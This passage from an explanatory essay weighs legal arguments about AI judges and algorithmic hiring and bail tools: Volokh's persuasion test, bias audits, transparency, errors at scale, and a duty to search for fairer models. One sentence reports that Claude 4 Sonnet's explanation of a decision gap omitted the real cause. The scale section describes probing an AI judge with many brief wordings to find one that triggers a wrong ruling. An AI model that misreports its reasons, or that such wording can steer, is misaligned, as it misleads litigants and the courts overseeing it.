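| A hiring test under federal law | Nothing, though validation helps if someone sues | Sue over the gap |
| An AI hiring tool in Illinois | Notice | File a discrimination complaint |
| An AI hiring tool in New York City | An audit, with no minimum ratio | Complain to the city |
| Face recognition by police in England and Wales | Reasonable steps to check for bias | Challenge the police in court |
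| A high-risk system under the EU's AI Act | Checks of data and accuracy | Complain to a regulator, which can impose fines |

### Volokh's test for an AI judge

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), an essay by a law professor, makes the best-known case for holding AI judges to the same standard as people. It starts from the principle that if a program's decisions are good enough, it should not matter whether the program reasons as a person does. The essay was a thought experiment, because no program could then write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity.

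The program would compete against perhaps ten average judges on perhaps ten tasks. A panel of experts would read all the opinions without knowing which came from the program. The program would pass if the panel found its opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's. It would not have to match the best judge, because courts can't staff themselves only with the best judges. A program meant for the Supreme Court would face stiffer competition, because the average candidate for that court is better.

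Volokh chose persuasion as the test because experts can't look up the right answer to most legal questions. An AI judge would write the most persuasive argument it could for each possible result, then choose the result with the best argument. If the experts are persuaded, they believe the decision is correct, so they can hardly say that the program judges badly. Questions of fact need a different test, in which the program hears invented witnesses and the examiners know which of them are lying.

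Courts could give the program authority gradually. It might first draft opinions for human judges, and if they kept adopting its drafts, a court could let it decide cases itself. Businesses could also try it in private arbitration, where both sides agree to accept its decisions.

Volokh proposes two safeguards against prejudice. First, programmers could tell the program to ignore race, and could vet its training data. Second, examiners would regularly test the program with pairs of cases that differ only in a witness's race or sex. The program would have to forget each case before deciding the next. If its decisions differed within a pair, the examiners would ask it why, and if the answer didn't persuade them, the programmers would change the program.

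Volokh concedes that an AI judge might still develop biases that are "too subtle to notice or too hard to prove", such as drawing unfair inferences that nobody can link to race or sex. The reply is that human judges also have hidden biases, which are usually harder to find because nobody can ask a judge to decide the same case twice with a different defendant. A court should therefore ask only whether AI judges are at least as fair as human ones.

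### Whether the safeguards would show that an AI judge is fair

Each safeguard depends on something that can be tested. To illustrate biased training data, Volokh imagines records in which courts convicted 95% of Black defendants and 75% of White ones. Someone vetting those records would need to know how many defendants in each group were guilty, but the records contain only verdicts. Telling the program to ignore race would leave proxies for race in place, as in the postcode example.

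The paired cases are better evidence, but like other matched-pair tests, they miss gaps caused by proxies and cover only the prompts and cases the examiners try. Asking the program to explain a difference adds little, because its answer may leave out the real cause, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did.

The panel would probably miss a gap between groups as well. If an AI judge detained 45% of defendants from one group and 40% of equally risky defendants from another, every opinion might still be persuasive, because many of these cases could reasonably go either way. Detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 1,530 cases per group, far more than the ten tasks in Volokh's illustration. The panel's members might also share the program's bias. Volokh accepts this but replies that the people who choose human judges are biased too.

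A court that requires an AI judge to be "at least as fair" as a person needs to measure bias in both. The reply that human judges are no better is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't show that the AI meets this standard. For some biases, the court could make the comparison. For example, it could calculate a model's unwarranted racial gap and compare it with the one that researchers found among New York's bail judges. But if a bias is too subtle to notice, nobody can confirm that it is smaller than the human one. For biases that nobody has thought of, the court has to decide whether to give the benefit of the doubt to the program or to the existing judges, and it can't settle that by measuring known biases.

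Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, asks what could show that an AI judge is more accurate than a person, and not just more persuasive. General agreement could be one way to show this. In baseball, even critics of the machines that call balls and strikes admit that the machines are more accurate than human umpires, who get about 8% of these calls wrong. Agreement was easier to reach in baseball than it would be in law, though people also dispute exactly where the strike zone is.

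Another approach is to compare the results of human and automated decisions, as researchers have done for bail. Hasday suggests testing whether an AI judge matches appellate judges' decisions better than lower-court judges do. This test would reward agreement with higher courts, even where their decisions are biased.

Hasday argues that a program that reproduces the majority view of qualified judges could be more accurate than one judge. This follows from the Condorcet jury theorem. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. But if a shared prejudice makes each judge right only 45% of the time on some kind of case, the majority will be right only about 38% of the time. The argument therefore depends on evidence about how accurate the judges are on each kind of case.

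### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that courts can find out more about a model than about a person. Managers accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why they chose as they did. Nobody can tell what a model will decide by reading its code either, but an investigator can run the model to see what it decides.

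"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes the trainer, the program that makes the model, from the screener, the model that scores people. An investigator can change one detail of an application and run it through the screener again. The trainer's records show which data the developer used and what outcome the developer told it to predict. This evidence can help show whether a gap between groups comes from the choice of outcome, the inputs, or differences that existed before anyone applied. Researchers traced the bias in a health-care algorithm in this way, finding that it came from using cost as the outcome to predict.

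Kleinberg and colleagues would also let some models use race. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than for equally able White students. A model without data on race has to treat a weak letter as the same signal for everyone, while a model with that data may learn that Black students with weak letters do better in college than the letters suggest, and correct for it. But Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that antidiscrimination law is often meant to prevent this use of race.

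Detecting discrimination by an algorithm depends on records. "Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" argues that the law should require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. It warns that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. California's four-year record-keeping rule is a step in that direction. Keeping complete records is harder for an employer that rents a commercial language model, because it never had the training data.

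If a model had recommended McCleskey's sentence and his lawyers had access to it, they could have changed the victim's race and run the case again. That might have supplied the evidence about his own case that the statistics lacked. But the Court required a discriminatory purpose, and a model that gives a different answer for a different race need not reflect anyone's purpose. Such experiments can make it easier to prove what caused a decision, but whether that cause is enough depends on the legal standard.

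### A double standard for explanations

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that the demand for automated systems to explain their decisions can be unrealistically high because people overestimate how well humans explain their own. Judges are expected to give reasons for a decision, such as the defendant's record of missing court, but not to describe the brain processes behind it. The paper argues for the same sort of explanation from automated systems, instead of an account of their internal workings.

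In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard of transparency. They argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and they apply their conclusions to areas such as automated transport.

One reason to set a stricter standard for automated decisions is that people have long experience with human mistakes. If a recruiter says an applicant lacked experience, a manager has a fair idea of how that recruiter will treat similar applicants. The same explanation from a model is a less reliable guide to its later decisions, because a description of the company's culture can change whom the model favors.

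Researchers could test this argument for a double standard by giving people explanations from recruiters and models and asking them to predict each one's next decisions. If people predicted both equally well, the argument would be much weaker. If they predicted models less well, it would make sense to demand inspection of a model's workings wherever that improved the predictions. Someone who thinks that everyone judged by a machine deserves a fuller explanation as a matter of respect could keep that view whatever the result.

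### One mistake repeated many times

Creel and Hellman's concern about shared algorithms is an objection to judging a system only by its average error rate. Suppose human judges wrongly detain 5% of defendants, a model wrongly detains 4%, and 100,000 people each appear in court five times. For simplicity, assume that the judges' mistakes are independent and that the model always makes the same mistake about the same person.

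| | Five different judges | The same model five times |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful detentions | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| People wrongly detained at least once | about 22,600 | 4,000 |
| People wrongly detained all five times | almost certainly none | 4,000 |

The model makes fewer mistakes and harms fewer people, so it would pass Volokh's comparison. But 4,000 people never get a correct decision. Hedden and Raghavan reply, in the case of hiring, that a fixed number of jobs leaves the same number of people without one. That reply doesn't apply here, because courts don't have to jail a fixed number of people.

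Human mistakes aren't independent in practice either. Volokh notes that judges may share a culture, a social background and an education, and therefore prejudices. Assessing the argument from scale therefore requires evidence on how often different judges would make the same mistake about the same person, compared with different models. Records from deployed hiring models don't provide this evidence, because they don't distinguish shared mistakes from correct rejections of weak applicants. Even with perfect figures, people could disagree about whether it is worse for 4,000 people to suffer five wrongful detentions each or for 22,600 people to suffer one or two.

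Volokh also takes scale seriously because hacking a widely used program could affect every case it decides, while bribing one judge affects only that judge's cases. Certain wording in a brief might cause the program to rule wrongly for the side that used it. A litigant could try thousands of versions of a brief if the program were public. If one wording in 500 exploited a fault, someone who tried 1,000 unrelated wordings would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one that worked. But public access would let advocacy groups run their own tests for bias.

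As a partial remedy, Volokh suggests letting several independently written programs vote. If three programs each err independently in 4% of cases, a majority will be wrong in only about 0.5%. Programs trained on the same past cases would share many of their mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Volokh calls these dangers "major concerns" but tentatively concludes that they don't rule out AI judges.

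### Who answers for the decision

Another argument for a stricter standard is that someone should be accountable. A judge swears an oath, and Congress can remove a judge for serious misconduct. Neither an oath nor removal would mean much for a program, which has no career or honor to lose. Volokh regards oaths and personal responsibility as ways to get fair decisions, which a program might reach by other means.

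People who make decisions are also less accountable than they may seem. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings, but a company that uses a biased hiring model can be liable under Title VII. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its screening tools. Under the *Bridges* ruling, the police remained responsible even though their supplier would not reveal its data.

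Whether these rules work should be judged by evidence, such as how many people with a valid complaint discover it and obtain a remedy. New York City's weak enforcement of its audit law is a reason to doubt that they do. Someone might also argue that a person who loses their liberty is entitled to have another person take responsibility for that loss. Better enforcement would not meet this objection, because it would provide compensation rather than a decision-maker who can feel how serious the decision is.

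### A correct decision without a reason

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) directly disputes Volokh's principle that only the output matters. It grants that an AI judge might one day write exactly what a good human judge would, but argues that courts should still not use one.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi compares AI judges to two imaginary ones. A Martian who knows the position of every particle uses physics to predict each word of a human judge's ruling. A "syntax monster" makes the same prediction from patterns in earlier texts. Each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully talk only about particles, and the monster only about word patterns. These are the wrong kind of answer, because Tom wants to know what justifies the payment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI judges have the same problem because they reach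 decisions through statistical correlations.

On Volokh's view, an AI judge need only give good legal reasons that support its decision. It does not have to report how it reached the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a justification added afterwards is not the basis of the decision. This matters most when the law allows several answers, since the chosen answer is then right partly because a legitimate process produced it, and people can defend a process that decides by reasons. A human judge could supply those reasons by reviewing every case from the beginning, but that would make the AI judge redundant.

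Ebrahimi Afrouzi gives two answers to the objection that human judges may not know their real reasons either. First, if the objection worked, it would discredit human courts without justifying AI ones. Second, it compares the wrong things. Activity in a judge's brain corresponds to the electricity in a computer's circuits, not to the statistical process that runs on them. A judge's reasoning happens at a higher level, and many philosophers hold that it can't be reduced to the activity of brain cells.

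The argument is stronger against AI judges than against other systems. An economic forecast needs no justification of this kind, so a syntax monster could write the forecast. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks some loan decisions need such a justification. Most American employers don't have to give rejected applicants a reason, so the argument is weaker against a hiring model unless one thinks that employers should.

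Evidence bears on the premise that human judges actually decide by the reasons they give. In the simulated war crimes appeal, federal judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant, though the law gave them no reason to do so. The human process therefore deserves less deference than the argument requires. Better technology would not refute the other premise, that a decision reached through correlations can't be based on a reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi maintains it even while assuming that a machine understands its own judgments and is conscious. A perfect record would be enough for Volokh, but it would not persuade someone who accepts that premise.

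### A duty to search for a less discriminatory model

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) propose requiring companies to make a reasonable search for alternatives before using a model with adverse impact for jobs, housing or credit. The search would be for a model that is about as accurate and has a smaller gap between groups.

Some researchers argue that a similarly accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, because many different models can perform the same task about equally well (model multiplicity). Under the usual reading of the law, the rejected applicant has to find that model, but applicants rarely have the data, money or skill to build rival models. The developer has all three and already tries many versions in search of accuracy, so it could also compare their gaps.

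The proposal has some support in older law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that employers had to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial effect. In 1975 the Supreme Court described finding an alternative as something the worker could do after the employer had justified its test. Three years later, the Uniform Guidelines still called for employers to search for alternatives when they validated a test. Congress didn't clearly resolve the matter in 1991, when it told courts to use the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision made such cases harder to win. Black and colleagues conclude that courts could still treat a search as part of the employer's own defense. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the burden to stay with the person suing.

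The premise that a search can find a less discriminatory model with comparable performance is mostly sound. Black and colleagues report that independent monitors of Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning, found such a model after a fairly limited search. They also admit that a large improvement isn't guaranteed. A very accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, developers can't know in advance which changes will help, and searching costs money. In experiments by Laufer and colleagues, searches worked on one dataset but not on another. These results support a duty to search, but they don't justify presuming that a company didn't try because it found nothing.

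A court would also need to define "about as accurate". Suppose the law allowed a difference of one percentage point. If a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy measured on 200 test cases has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a company with that little data often couldn't tell whether an alternative qualified. With 10,000 cases the standard error is 0.4 points. What counts as a reasonable search therefore has to depend on how much data a company has.

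The legal objection is more fundamental. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a neutral-looking choice is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and cites a court decision that applied similar reasoning to sex. Suppose one model for screening dispatcher applicants would select 35 women and 50 men for interviews, and an equally accurate one would select 42 of each. A company that picks the second because of those numbers turns away at least eight men whom the first would have selected.

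*Ricci* partly supports the company. New Haven threw out the results of an exam that people had already taken. The Supreme Court said that employers may consider how to design a test fairly before they give it, and a company that compares models before anyone applies is closer to designing a test. If the models are equally accurate, the eight men also had no better claim to an interview than the women who replaced them. But the men could answer that they lost their interviews because of their sex, and measuring either model more accurately would not show whether that wronged them.
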